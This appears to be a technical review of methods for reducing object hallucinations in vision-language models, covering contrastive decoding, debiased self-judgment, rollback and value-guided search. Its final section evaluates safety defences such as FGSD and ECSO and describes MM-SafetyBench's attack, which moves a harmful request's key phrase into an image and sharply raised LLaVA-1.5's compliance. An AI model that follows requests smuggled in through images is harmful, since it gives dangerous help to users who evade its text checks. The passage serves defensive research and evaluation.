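Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, used the same formula to choose words. Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), adapts a technique from text-only models. It runs the model twice for every token, once with the original image and once with a copy covered in random noise. It then combines the two sets of logits:

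VCD logit = (1 + α) × logit with the original image − α × logit with the noisy image

The noise is meant to bring out the language prior. Leng and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise, "black" became a less probable answer for the banana's colour, while "yellow" and "green" became more probable. Subtracting the noisy logits penalises words that remain likely when noise obscures the picture. Leng and colleagues compare this with classifier-free guidance in image generation, which uses a similar formula to make a picture follow its prompt more closely.

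In the kitchen caption from earlier, "microwave" had a logit of 3, "window" 2 and "kettle" 1. Suppose the noisy image gives them logits of 3.5, 1 and 1. At α = 1, the combined logits are 2.5, 3 and 1, so "window" overtakes "microwave", and the probability of "window" rises from 24% to 57%.

Applying the subtraction to the whole vocabulary can also promote absurd words. If "giraffe" had a logit of −4 with the original image and −12 with the noisy one, its combined logit would be 4, higher than any of the others. To prevent this, Leng and colleagues keep only tokens whose original probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, usually 10%. "Microwave" had a probability of 67%, so the cut-off is 6.7%, which keeps "kettle" at 9% and removes "giraffe" at less than 0.1%. They explain that the model's output contains valid grammar and common sense even when the image is distorted, and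 a blanket penalty would damage both.

Other researchers removed the image altogether before Yang and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues used the same formula with no image or with a placeholder. The *M3ID* method also compares predictions with and without the image, according to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024).

Yang and colleagues' main change is to apply the contrast to the judge's answer instead of the next word of the caption. The model writes its candidate sentences as usual, and the formula only changes their ranking. Because the formula cannot insert "giraffe" into a sentence, it needs no cut-off for implausible tokens, but it cannot produce a correct sentence if every candidate is wrong. The correction requires two judgments per candidate sentence, whereas VCD requires two predictions per token.

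Even with the shared formula, the image's contribution may not separate true sentences from false ones. On yes/no questions about objects, Bendre and colleagues found that VCD's correction separated correct "yes" answers from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of only 0.523, where 0.5 is chance.

### Withholding the caption instead of the image

Liu and colleagues address a different influence of text, that of the words the model has already written. They found that the image influenced captions more under VCD than under ordinary decoding, but its influence still fell sharply after the beginning of the caption. Their method, Language-Prior-Free Verification, therefore keeps the image and withholds the caption.

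Each object's score is its probability when the model has to name one element of the image. This is the test in which AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Withholding the caption stops a false "stove" from making "microwave" more likely, but the model may still favour common objects because of its training, so the name "debiased" overstates what the method does. The objects also share a total probability of 1. If a picture contains 20 equally prominent objects, each can get at most 5%, and a small fork may get much less. Liu and colleagues therefore use a threshold of only 0.01 in their analysis of the method.

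The most effective procedure generates several captions, deletes sentences that contain low-scoring objects, and has the model combine the rest. With three captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 50.0 to 22.8, compared with 48.6 for VCD. The F1 score, which also falls when captions leave out real objects, rose slightly from 75.1 to 76.1. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 35.6 to 8.4, but F1 also fell, from 74.4 to 70.6, so the captions omitted more of the objects in the pictures.

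The two corrections can be used together. Yang and colleagues leave the earlier caption out of the judging prompt, then use the blind score to correct for the expectations that remain. Liu and colleagues could correct their object scores in a similar way. Subtracting each object's log-probability without the image would reduce the advantage of common objects.

### Training a probe with blacked-out images

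*Grounded or Guessing?* uses blind images to train a probe, a small neural network that reads an LVLM's hidden states and estimates the probability that the LVLM will answer a question correctly. The method, BICR (Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking), leaves the LVLM itself unchanged.

For each training question, software records the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. It does this once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. The probe turns each hidden state into a confidence between 0 and 1. Training pushes the confidence with the real image towards 1 if the model's answer was correct and towards 0 if it was wrong. For correct answers, a further penalty compares the two confidences:

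penalty = max(0, γ − (confidence with the real image − confidence with the black image))

The margin γ sets how far apart the probe's confidences with the real image and the black image should be. Suppose γ is 0.15 and the confidence with the real image is 0.80. The penalty is 0.10 if the confidence with the black image is 0.75, and there is no penalty if it is 0.60. Wrong answers are exempt because they would be wrong however much the model had used the image.

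After training, BICR needs only the real image, so it avoids the second pass that the debiased score requires. However, training its probe took labelled data, in this case 20,000 questions on which GPT-5-mini marked the LVLM's answers as correct or incorrect. BICR also computes its confidence from the hidden state before there is an answer, so the confidence is the same whatever the model writes. It can help decide whether to trust a model on a question, but it cannot rank five candidate sentences about the same image.

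The researchers tested BICR on five LVLMs with about 30,500 questions on topics including everyday objects, medical images, financial charts and college subjects. They measured AUROC and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The table compares BICR with two of the seven alternatives. P(I Know) uses the same kind of probe, trained without black images.

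| Method | Needs labelled training data | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | Yes | 78.63% | 7.09% |
| P(I Know) | Yes | 76.57% | 9.31% |
| P(True) | No | 55.66% | 38.04% |

P(True), the closest of these to plain self-judgment, did little better than guessing. BICR beat it by 23 percentage points, and P(I Know), which also trains a probe on hidden states, beat it by 21. Most of BICR's advantage over P(True) therefore comes from training the probe, and the blind images account for a smaller gain.

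Qwen3-VL-8B had an AUROC of only 0.55 with P(True) in *Grounded or Guessing?*, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 on Wang and Lai's object questions. The questions in *Grounded or Guessing?* are more varied, and many are harder. The model also had to judge a proposed answer by choosing "A" for no or "B" for yes, whereas Wang and Lai asked it directly whether an object was present. The results do not show which difference matters more.

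The main comparison doesn't include a version of P(True) corrected with a blind score, so it doesn't show how much Yang and colleagues' formula would have helped. In a separate test, BICR detected hallucinated answers better than a confidence signal derived from VCD did.

### No image, noise or a black picture

Each of these methods depends on what the model gets in place of the real image. Ideally, the replacement would provide no information about whether a sentence is true and otherwise leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but none of the usual options fully achieves this.

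Removing the image removes all visual information, but it also changes the structure of the prompt. LLaVA-1.5, for example, loses 576 visual tokens. Part of the difference between the two scores may therefore reflect the unusual input rather than the missing evidence. A placeholder token has a similar problem, though it marks where the image would have been.

Noise keeps the prompt's structure but may leave some of the picture visible. Suppose a fraction λ of the image's evidence survives, so that Score′ = p + λe. The debiased score becomes:

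S = p + (1 + α − αλ)e

At α = 1, if 30% of the evidence survives, the image counts 1.7 times instead of twice, so the correction is weaker but works in the same direction. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of such leakage. Answers based on VCD's noisy images shared over 30% of their image-related words with the normal answers.

Zhao and colleagues instead use a different real photograph, chosen at random or for being very unlike the original. This reduced the overlap to about 0.11%. They also distinguish priors that keep text fluent from those that cause hallucinations. If the two photographs lead to almost identical next-token probabilities, they treat the prior as useful and leave the logits unchanged. On POPE's random questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 83.5% with ordinary sampling, 85.3% with VCD and 87.9% with this method. The methods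 also use different contrast strengths, so the choice of photograph may not account for the whole improvement.

A different photograph is less suitable for judging sentences because the resulting score measures whether the sentence is true of that photograph. If the model sees a beach and has to judge "There is a microwave on the counter", it should answer "no", however plausible the sentence is for a kitchen. A vague sentence that also fits the beach, such as "The scene is bright", could get a high blind score and an undeserved penalty.

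A black image raises the same difficulty, because it contains no microwave either. BICR can partly avoid this because its probe learns from examples how to use the black image, whereas Yang and colleagues' formula subtracts the blind score as it is. Zhang and colleagues found that noise and plain black or white images did not consistently improve accuracy, and the results varied with the type of question. They removed the image or used a placeholder instead.

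*Grounded or Guessing?* reached a different conclusion for its probe. On Qwen3-VL-8B, training with black images gave an AUROC of 0.80, while white, noisy, blurred and pixel-shuffled images gave 0.68 to 0.72. The comparison did not include removing the image.

The size of black's advantage is doubtful because the reported figures are inconsistent. Random guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve about equal to the share of correct answers, which was 69% for this model, yet the reported areas for the alternatives are only 0.51 to 0.54. Values that low are mathematically impossible with an AUROC of around 0.7 on the same questions. The researchers may have used different questions for the alternatives or averaged their results differently.

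Before using a blind condition for self-judgment, a developer can test it on pairs such as "There is a sink in the kitchen" and "There is a giraffe in the kitchen". A useful blind score should be clearly higher for the sink. If the model answers both with the same confident "no", the score reflects the missing or irrelevant picture, and subtracting it will do little to correct for plausibility.

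## Choosing sentences by score while the model writes

One false object in a caption can lead to another, so it helps to catch errors before the caption is finished. Yang and colleagues do this with Debiased Self-Guided Decoding (DSGD), in which the model writes several versions of each sentence and software keeps the one with the highest debiased self-judgment score. Another approach, rollback, lets the model write normally but deletes and rewrites any object that fails a check.

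### Five candidates for each sentence

DSGD builds a caption in a loop:

1. The model writes five candidates for the next sentence, all continuing the same caption.
2. The model judges each candidate with the image and again without it.
3. Software computes the five debiased scores and adds the highest-scoring candidate to the caption.
4. The loop repeats until the model produces the token that ends the text.

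Each sentence therefore takes ten judge passes, and a caption of five sentences takes 50. A judge pass takes much less compute than writing a sentence, because the model reads a short prompt and the method uses only the logits for the first token of its answer. The five blind passes take even less, because they contain no visual tokens.

Ordinary beam search would tend to produce five near-copies, such as "A microwave is on the counter" and "A microwave sits on the counter". Yang and colleagues use group beam search, which divides the beams into groups that take turns choosing each token. A token's log-probability falls by a fixed penalty for each earlier group that chose it at the same position. A penalty of 3.0 has the same effect as dividing the token's probability by about 20 if one earlier group chose it, or by about 400 if two did.

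Each of the five groups has one beam and produces one candidate sentence, which ends at its first full stop. The first group has no penalty and should produce the same sentence as greedy decoding, while the penalty on the other groups pushes them toward different wordings.

Yang and colleagues set α to 1 and say they chose the search settings to balance variety and quality. In the appendix, they plot LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR scores for different beam counts, diversity penalties and values of α, but they do not discuss the results in the text.

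Suppose the caption so far is "A kitchen has a stove, a sink and a window", and the picture also shows a cat asleep in the sink. With invented scores, one step could look like this:

| Candidate | True? | Score with the image | Blind score | Debiased score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a microwave on the counter. | No | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| A cat is asleep in the sink. | Yes | 17.5 | 14 | 21 |
| A kettle is on the stove. | No | 16.5 | 16 | 17 |
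| Light comes in through the window. | Yes | 17.9 | 16.5 | 19.3 |
| The kitchen looks clean and modern. | Unclear | 17.2 | 16.4 | 18 |

With the correction, the cat sentence scores highest, so the software adds it instead of the microwave sentence it would otherwise have chosen. The next five candidates all continue from the cat sentence.

### Results on short captions

Yang and colleagues tested DSGD on 500 MSCOCO images. The table shows CHAIR_S followed by CHAIR_I, both in percent, for DSGD and some of the methods they compared it with. HALC corrects tokens during decoding by contrasting different views of the image.

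| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 22.4 / 5.8 | 29.0 / 12.9 | 23.1 / 8.4 | 1.1 |
| Beam search | 19.6 / 6.3 | 31.8 / 14.3 | 22.5 / 8.1 | 2.0 |
| VCD | 20.7 / 5.3 | 25.8 / 7.1 | 25.5 / 9.2 | 9.9 |
| LURE | 18.0 / 4.5 | 31.0 / 11.9 | 16.4 / 6.4 | 3.9 |
| HALC | 15.9 / 3.5 | 27.2 / 10.3 | 21.1 / 7.4 | Not reported |
| DSGD | 15.2 / 4.0 | 20.1 / 6.9 | 14.2 / 4.5 | 3.5 |

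DSGD had the lowest CHAIR_S on all three models, but its lead over HALC on LLaVA-1.5 was only three or four captions out of 500, and HALC had the better CHAIR_I on that model. DSGD's advantage is much clearer on the other two models. The paper's text reports a 47.6% reduction for mPLUG-Owl2, but its table implies 38.5% for CHAIR_S and 46.4% for CHAIR_I.

Searching through more possible texts does not explain the improvement. *SAKED* (2026) tested five LVLMs and found that beam search had a slightly worse average CHAIR_S than greedy decoding (44.6 versus 42.8, where lower is better). Yang and colleagues also attribute the gain to the scoring, based on their ablation.

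On FaithScore, which also covers colours and positions, DSGD raised LLaVA-1.5's share of true facts from 84.6% to 89.3%, while LURE reached 88.8%. DSGD also raised the share of error-free descriptive sub-sentences from 66.3% to 75.1%, and no other method exceeded 67.9%. DSGD and LURE thus left similar shares of false facts, but DSGD's were concentrated in fewer sub-sentences, as one would expect from a method that accepts or rejects whole sentences.

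These captions were probably short. The running-time table lists the benchmark as CHAIR64, and *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) limits captions to 64 new tokens when measuring CHAIR. In Yang and colleagues' training experiments, LLaVA-1.5 starts from a CHAIR_S of 48.8 instead of 22.4, which suggests those captions were longer. The main results may therefore be weak evidence about the later parts of long captions, where errors are more common and self-judgment is weaker.

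The paper also does not report how many real objects DSGD's captions leave out. BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human-written ones, rose on all three models, but it does not measure omissions directly. Both captions in the one pair the paper prints have five sentences, but DSGD's has 76 words and the original has 102. DSGD's caption adds mustard, relish and chips but leaves out the chairs. One example can't show a general pattern, but a sentence that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so an accuracy score may favour it.

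DSGD took 3.5 seconds, about three times as long as greedy decoding and about a third as long as VCD. The comparison with VCD probably depends on the software, because VCD makes two predictions per token and should take roughly twice as long as greedy decoding, but here it took nine times as long.

### True sentences that lead to false ones

DSGD is greedy at the sentence level because it picks the best next sentence without considering what the model is likely to write afterwards. In the kitchen example, "A cat is asleep in the sink" is true but could lead the model to add a food bowl that isn't there, while "Light comes in through the window" might lead to a correct description of the trees outside.

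A value model tries to account for this by predicting the quality of a sentence together with that of the sentences likely to follow. Suppose the cat sentence earns a reward of 0.9 and its likely continuation 0.2, while the window sentence earns 0.8 and its continuation also 0.8. If the next sentence counts for 90% as much as the current one, their values are:

cat: 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.08

window: 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52

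The window sentence is now the better choice, although its immediate reward is lower.

*Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension* (2024) tested this idea with a value model called VisVM. For each of 500 MSCOCO images, LLaVA-Next-7B wrote six candidate sentences. VisVM and CLIP, which does not look ahead, each chose one. LLaVA-Next-7B then completed both captions with greedy decoding. The captions continued from VisVM's choices contained fewer hallucinations. Since the candidates and the decoding rule were the same, the difference came from the chosen sentence and its effect on the rest of the caption.

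Looking ahead this way takes a lot of computation. Deria, Dukre and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment*, compared their method, ViMaR, with a version of VisVM that scored 30 candidates for every sentence. ViMaR first chooses among 30 complete captions, then searches again only where the chosen caption is poorly supported or leaves something out. They report that ViMaR is more than four times as fast as VisVM. In comparisons on 300 images, human annotators preferred ViMaR's caption 64% of the time.

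Both value models learn from CLIP scores, so neither relies on self-judgment. Debiased self-judgment scores could replace CLIP scores as the reward, but the value model would still need training, and ViMaR's training used 732,000 examples of consecutive sentences. Deria and colleagues describe a penalty for sentences that match the image poorly, but their printed formula gives those sentences a positive reward that grows as the match gets worse, so anyone reusing the formula should check its sign.

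### When every candidate is wrong

DSGD always adds one of its five candidates. If all five are false, it adds the false sentence with the highest score.

Models often repeat the same false object across responses to an image, so errors in the five candidates are not independent. If they were, and each candidate had a 30% chance of being false, all five would be false only 0.24% of the time. The diversity penalty can only partly prevent repeated errors because it applies to words, not claims. For example, "There is a microwave on the counter" and "On the counter sits a microwave" begin with different words but contain the same mistake.

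One remedy would be to set a minimum score. If no candidate reached it, the decoder could generate new candidates or end the caption. The minimum should apply to the log-odds, not the summed logits. Yang and colleagues do not test such a rule for captions.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) raises a more basic objection to self-verification, mainly for text. Checking and correcting both rely on the same internal representations, so a model may be unable to correct a mistaken belief. This limits self-verification for hallucinations that the model confirms when asked directly. But models deny many other hallucinations when asked, and software can act on those denials.

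### Checking each object as it appears

Wang and Lai's system, CLOSE, uses rollback to correct captions while the model writes them. When the model first mentions an object, CLOSE pauses the caption and prompts the model to say whether that object is in the image. If the object fails this check, CLOSE removes the word, bans it and has the model continue from an earlier point.

The user sets a refusal rate, q. CLOSE stores the risk scores of earlier object mentions and refuses a new mention if its score would fall in the top q of them. With 500 stored mentions and a q of 20%, it refuses an object that would rank among the 100 riskiest. The initial scores come from 100 to 200 unlabelled images, and CLOSE updates the refusal threshold after every ten new images. In 18 test runs, the actual refusal rate was always within 3.3 percentage points of q.

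This rule controls how many objects CLOSE refuses, not how many errors remain. If only 10% of a model's mentions are false, CLOSE with a q of 35% will refuse some real objects, however good the judge is. Wang and Lai therefore choose q separately for each model.

The simplest version uses only the model's "yes" probability. The full version also uses the classifier that reads the model's hidden states. To train it without labels, Wang and Lai combine four signs of a possible hallucination:

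- The word's hidden state changes little when a plain grey image replaces the picture.
- The hidden state is unlike those of earlier mentions.
- The model's internal state has drifted away from the image's content over the course of the caption.
- The model was undecided about which word to write.

They provisionally label the riskiest 12.5% of mentions as hallucinated and the safest 50% as real. The classifier learns from these labels, and its predictions help revise them over ten rounds.

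CLOSE then converts both scores to ranks and weights the yes/no question at 0.7 and the classifier at 0.3. Suppose a mention of a handbag ranks as riskier than 90% of earlier mentions on the yes/no question and riskier than 60% on the classifier. Its combined risk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. CLOSE rejects mentions whose combined risk exceeds the cut-off for the chosen q, so it would reject this one if the cut-off were 0.78.

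### Stopping the object from coming back

Banning a word often leads the model to express the same idea in other words. One test image shows a man in a kitchen, and LLaVA-1.5's original caption included a bowl, a cup and a microwave that were not in the labels. When CLOSE rejected these words, the model wrote "bowel", "bowels" and "microwaving". CLOSE detected these with a table of synonyms and rules for misspellings. After nine rollbacks, the caption contained none of the three objects and was five words longer than the original.

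CLOSE rolls back further after repeated refusals in a sentence. After the first, it normally returns to the object word. After the second, third or fourth, it returns to the start of the noun phrase, so the model cannot keep an opening such as "a large" and fill in another doubtful object. After the fifth, it ends the sentence early or deletes it. CLOSE allows at most 20 rollbacks per image.

A more serious loophole is that CLOSE normally checks only objects on a fixed list. In one caption, after CLOSE refused a toaster, Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned a blender instead, which was not in the picture either but was not on the list. Across 500 AMBER images, CLOSE reduced hallucinations of listed objects from 159 to zero, but hallucinations of unlisted objects rose from 153 to 210.

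Wang and Lai then expanded the list to about 21,000 nouns. Total hallucinations fell from 312 to nine, but the captions mentioned 24% fewer real objects. They counted an object as real or hallucinated only when two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 agreed.

### How many real objects rollback removes

Wang and Lai tested CLOSE on long captions of 500 MSCOCO images. In the table, "self-asking" uses the yes/no question alone, with the same rank threshold and rollback. "Real objects lost" is the number of real objects in the original caption that are missing from the new one.

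| Model and method | q | Hallucinated objects | Real objects lost | CHAIR_S | Time relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | – | 431 | 0 | 50.0 | 1.00 |
| Self-asking | 20% | 210 | 76 | 30.6 | 1.14 |
| Full method | 20% | 183 | 50 | 29.2 | 1.18 |
| Self-asking | 50% | 23 | 425 | 4.4 | 1.25 |
| Full method | 50% | 19 | 412 | 3.6 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | – | 440 | 0 | 57.8 | 1.00 |
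| Self-asking | 20% | 203 | 58 | 33.8 | 1.07 |
| Full method | 20% | 192 | 47 | 31.8 | 1.07 |
| Self-asking | 35% | 143 | 199 | 25.4 | 1.08 |
| Full method | 35% | 137 | 189 | 24.4 | 1.07 |

The yes/no question accounts for most of the benefit. At a q of 20%, asking it alone achieved 89% of the full method's reduction in hallucinated objects on LLaVA-1.5 and 96% on Qwen3-VL-8B. The classifier helped most clearly by reducing the number of real objects lost, from 76 to 50 on LLaVA-1.5, but it made little difference at higher refusal rates.

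At a moderate refusal rate of 20%, the full method lost only about 4% of the real objects on each model, and F1 rose slightly. The captions were only 4% shorter on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.5% shorter on Qwen3-VL-8B, so the improvement didn't come from shortening them.

Higher rates bring diminishing returns. On LLaVA-1.5, raising q from 20% to 40% removed another 148 hallucinated objects and lost another 226 real ones. Raising it from 40% to 50% removed only 16 more hallucinated objects and lost 136 more real ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B at 35%, most of the 137 remaining "hallucinations" are CHAIR scoring errors, such as counting the colour orange as a fruit.

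### Other ways to check during writing

Rollback works only as well as its verifier. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, use a similar design called Verifier-Guided Decoding (VGD), but train the verifier on more than 4,000 labelled object mentions. The verifier uses the model's attention to the image and to the first token of the prompt. Using only the model's confidence in the words it was writing raised the share of hallucinated objects on AMBER from 7.8% to 8.5%, while the full verifier lowered it to 4.4%.

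VGD also sets its threshold differently, aiming to keep a chosen share of real objects, such as 90%, on labelled images. This target is easier to interpret than a refusal rate, but it may not carry over to other images. On AMBER, the 90% setting lowered coverage of real objects only from 51.0% to 50.8% for LLaVA-1.5, but from 68.4% to 55.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

With q set to 20%, CLOSE reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination share on AMBER from 7.7% to 2.2%, with coverage of 50.3%. The two groups started from nearly identical baselines, so a trained verifier does not seem necessary for good results on this model. VGD took 1.61 times as long as greedy decoding, and CLOSE took 1.31 times as long on AMBER, but the two were run on different hardware.

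REVERSE fine-tunes a model to detect its own hallucinations, backtrack and try again. According to Yang, Liu and colleagues, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 50.0 to 37.0 at one setting and to 13.6 at a stricter one. The stricter setting also reduced coverage on AMBER from 51.0% to 26.9%.

*Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback* instead uses an image generator to draw a picture from the model's first answer, then uses the picture to help correct the next attempt. Its CHAIR_S was 3.0 and 2.6 percentage points lower than the second-best method's on the two models tested, and its captions mentioned more real objects than those from ordinary decoding. However, the image generator is the kind of outside model that self-judgment is meant to avoid.

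More elaborate self-checking may not help. *When to Rethink* (2026) compared five direct prompts for verifying an answer with prompts that had the model first write and answer one to three questions of its own. Changing only the prompt clearly changed the results, but extra questions did not reliably improve them, since each one could introduce new mistakes. This favours short, direct questions like those in CLOSE, though it is still worth testing the wording on the model in use.

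### Selection or rollback

No one has compared DSGD and CLOSE on the same captions. DSGD reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S by 32%, and CLOSE reduced it by 42% at a q of 20%. But CLOSE started from 50.0 and DSGD from 22.4, so these percentages do not show which method is better.

Selection suits short descriptions in which colours, positions and actions matter as much as objects. It needs no list of nouns, stored scores or threshold, so it works from the first image. It also leaves the model's sentences unchanged and bans no words. It suits some commercial models better than CLOSE, which needs control over the model while it writes. For selection, a developer can request several candidates and compute the log-odds from logprobs where these are available.

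Rollback suits long captions whose main errors are objects that aren't in the image. It can remove an object that appears in every candidate, and it needs only three or four questions per MSCOCO caption, compared with 50 judge passes for five sentences in DSGD. The refusal rate should depend on which mistake matters more. For example, a blind user may be in more danger from a caption that omits a real car than from one that adds a false bench, which favours a low rate. Objects mentioned late in a caption need more care, because a single threshold leads to many more refusals of real objects there.

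Software could also combine the two approaches by choosing the best of several sentences and rolling back any object that still fails a check. In the closest available test, Wang and Lai ran CLOSE with five-beam search on LLaVA-1.5. With several beams, CLOSE can often drop the one containing a refused object and continue with another. At a q of 30%, this reduced rollbacks from 1,184 to 101. Beam search lost 7% of the real objects, compared with 12% under greedy decoding, but it left 163 hallucinated objects instead of 92. Greedy decoding at a q of 20% left 183 and lost 4% of the real objects, so the extra beams did not clearly improve the trade-off.

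## Detecting and replacing unsafe answers

When a user asks for something dangerous, all five candidate sentences may be harmful, so choosing the best one does not help. Yang and colleagues therefore use Fine-Grained Self-Defence (FGSD) to decide whether the answer is acceptable at all. FGSD scores each sentence for harm and, if any score exceeds a threshold, replaces the whole answer with a refusal that explains why.

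### From a harmful sentence to a refusal

FGSD works on an answer that the model has already written:

1. The model judges whether each sentence contains harmful and unethical suggestions, once with the image and once without it.
2. Software combines the two "yes" scores, with α set to 0.1, into a debiased unsafety score.
3. If no score exceeds the threshold, the user gets the original answer.
4. If any score does, the model starts again from the words "Sorry, answering the question will generate harmful content, because".

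The model completes this opening with a reason. The opening makes an explanation much more likely than instructions, but the model could still describe a dangerous procedure while explaining why it is dangerous. Yang and colleagues do not describe any check of the second answer.

To set the threshold T, they generated 1,000 safe responses to ordinary prompts and scored every sentence. They took the highest unsafety score and rounded it up to one decimal place:

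T = ⌈10 × highest score⌉ / 10

If the highest score is 22.31, T is 22.4. The actual thresholds were 14.9 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 22.4 and 23 for the other two models, but the paper is inconsistent about whether LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP had the higher one.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bottle of bleach and asks whether it helps with a sore throat. With invented scores and a threshold of 22.4, FGSD might produce:

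| Sentence in the answer | Score with the image | Blind score | Debiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a white bottle. | 15 | 14 | 15.1 |
| It can soothe a sore throat. | 20.5 | 17 | 20.85 |
| Drink a small glass before bed. | 22 | 16 | 22.6 |

The third sentence exceeds the threshold, so the model has to write a refusal. The second is also dangerous but would not have triggered a refusal on its own.

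FGSD compares scores across different images, so the shared level of the logits matters more than in DSGD. This is another reason to use the log-odds.

### When the image makes a sentence harmful

Whether an answer is safe can depend on the image it refers to. "Drink a small glass before bed" is reasonable advice about herbal tea. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the words "drink it" become dangerous beside a picture of bleach. Yang and colleagues also show a case in which the model could not judge an answer's safety without the image.

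Often, however, the text is enough to detect an unsafe case. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a safety judge for robots on matched safe and unsafe scenes, and the judge caught most of the unsafe cases from text alone. Adding the image mainly reduced false alarms, from 30% to 15% of safe scenes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 25% to 14% for Qwen3-VL-32B. This supports FGSD's small α, which also keeps the method close to plain self-judgment. In the paper's ablation, the correction accounts for only a small part of the benefit.

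In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching a blank image made models refuse more borderline harmless requests but not more neutral ones. The mere presence of an image may therefore also affect the difference between the two judgments.

Images can also hide the harmful part of a request. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *MM-SafetyBench* to test this. GPT-4 wrote 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, such as fraud and hate speech. The researchers made three versions of each question, moving its key phrase from the text into a generated picture, an image of the written phrase, or a combination of the two, for a total of 5,040 text-image pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 5% of the requests about illegal activity when they were in plain text and 77% when the combined image carried the key phrase.

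The judge has an easier task than the writer in these cases because a harmful answer usually names what the question left out. Good results on this benchmark therefore don't show that the judge uses the image. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) makes a related point about requests: a model can label a request's safety correctly without using the image if the text already reveals the risk. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tests for this by changing the evidence that determines whether a situation is safe. For FGSD, a developer could keep the sentence about drinking a small glass, replace the bleach with tea, and check that the unsafety score falls.

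### Results on six kinds of harmful request

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so lower is better. Yang and colleagues measured it in six of the 13 scenarios. They compared FGSD against ECSO, an earlier method based on self-judgment, and against using no defence. The table shows the rates in percent.

| Scenario | LLaVA-1.5: none / ECSO / FGSD | InstructBLIP: none / FGSD | mPLUG-Owl2: none / ECSO / FGSD |
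|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 89.7 / 37.1 / 15.3 | 69.1 / 17.8 | 94.8 / 22.7 / 13.7 |
| Hate speech | 65.0 / 20.2 / 26.2 | 44.1 / 18.6 | 81.6 / 28.2 / 19.1 |
| Malware | 63.6 / 20.5 / 17.9 | 45.5 / 20.3 | 81.8 / 38.6 / 33.0 |
| Fraud | 74.0 / 31.2 / 15.6 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 85.7 / 24.0 / 12.4 |
| Pornography | 78.0 / 63.3 / 21.8 | 43.1 / 40.1 | 75.2 / 69.7 / 38.5 |
| Privacy violation | 68.3 / 35.3 / 18.9 | 49.6 / 33.5 | 88.5 / 86.3 / 31.2 |
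| Average | 73.1 / 34.6 / 19.3 | 49.2 / 25.8 | 84.6 / 44.9 / 24.7 |

FGSD greatly reduced the average on all three models, although it barely helped InstructBLIP with pornography. If every replacement was safe, these averages mean that FGSD missed about 26% of the harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5 (19.3 / 73.1), 52% from InstructBLIP and 29% from mPLUG-Owl2.

The results may not extend to the other scenarios. On legal, financial and health questions, the benchmark counts an answer as safe only if the model states that it is not qualified and warns of the risks. A judge looking for "harmful and unethical suggestions" would probably accept sensible financial advice without a disclaimer.

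Yang and colleagues also do not compare FGSD with a much simpler defence. Liu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to refuse unsafe questions and explain why. On a smaller version of the benchmark covering all 13 scenarios, this reduced LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate from 77.3% to 15.7%. It helped other models less, and the two groups used different questions. But FGSD needs two extra judgments per sentence, so it should have to outperform this baseline.

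FGSD's fixed opening also makes grading harder. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) checked a program that detected refusals by looking for words such as "harmful". Some of the defences they tested made models use such words in ordinary answers. The program flagged 7,532 of 28,000 answers to harmless questions as refusals, while a model judge's labels implied only about 138. The same program would count every answer with FGSD's opening as a refusal, even if dangerous instructions followed.

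Model judges can make a similar mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they graded the answers. A fairer test would remove the fixed opening and grade only what the model wrote after it.

### Answering again without the image

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called ECSO. The model answers the question, then is given the question, image and answer and outputs "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is harmful. If it outputs "yes", it writes a caption of the image with the details relevant to the question, then answers again without the image, using the caption and an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

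Two observations led to this design. First, four of the five models tested gave harmless answers to only about 20% of malicious questions accompanied by ordinary images, but to nearly all of them without the images. Second, the models were much better at judging whether answers were safe. LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V-7B were over 95% accurate when judging 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5, with or without the image.

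ECSO did better in its original tests than in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Based on the harmless rates that Gou and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5, ECSO reduced average attack success in the same six scenarios from 56.2% to 15.1%, or by 73%. FGSD's reduction on that model was 74%. We can't rank the two methods from these figures because the starting attack success rates differ, and the images and grading may differ too. But the figures give reason to doubt FGSD's large lead in the table. Even there, ECSO did better than FGSD on hate speech with LLaVA-1.5.

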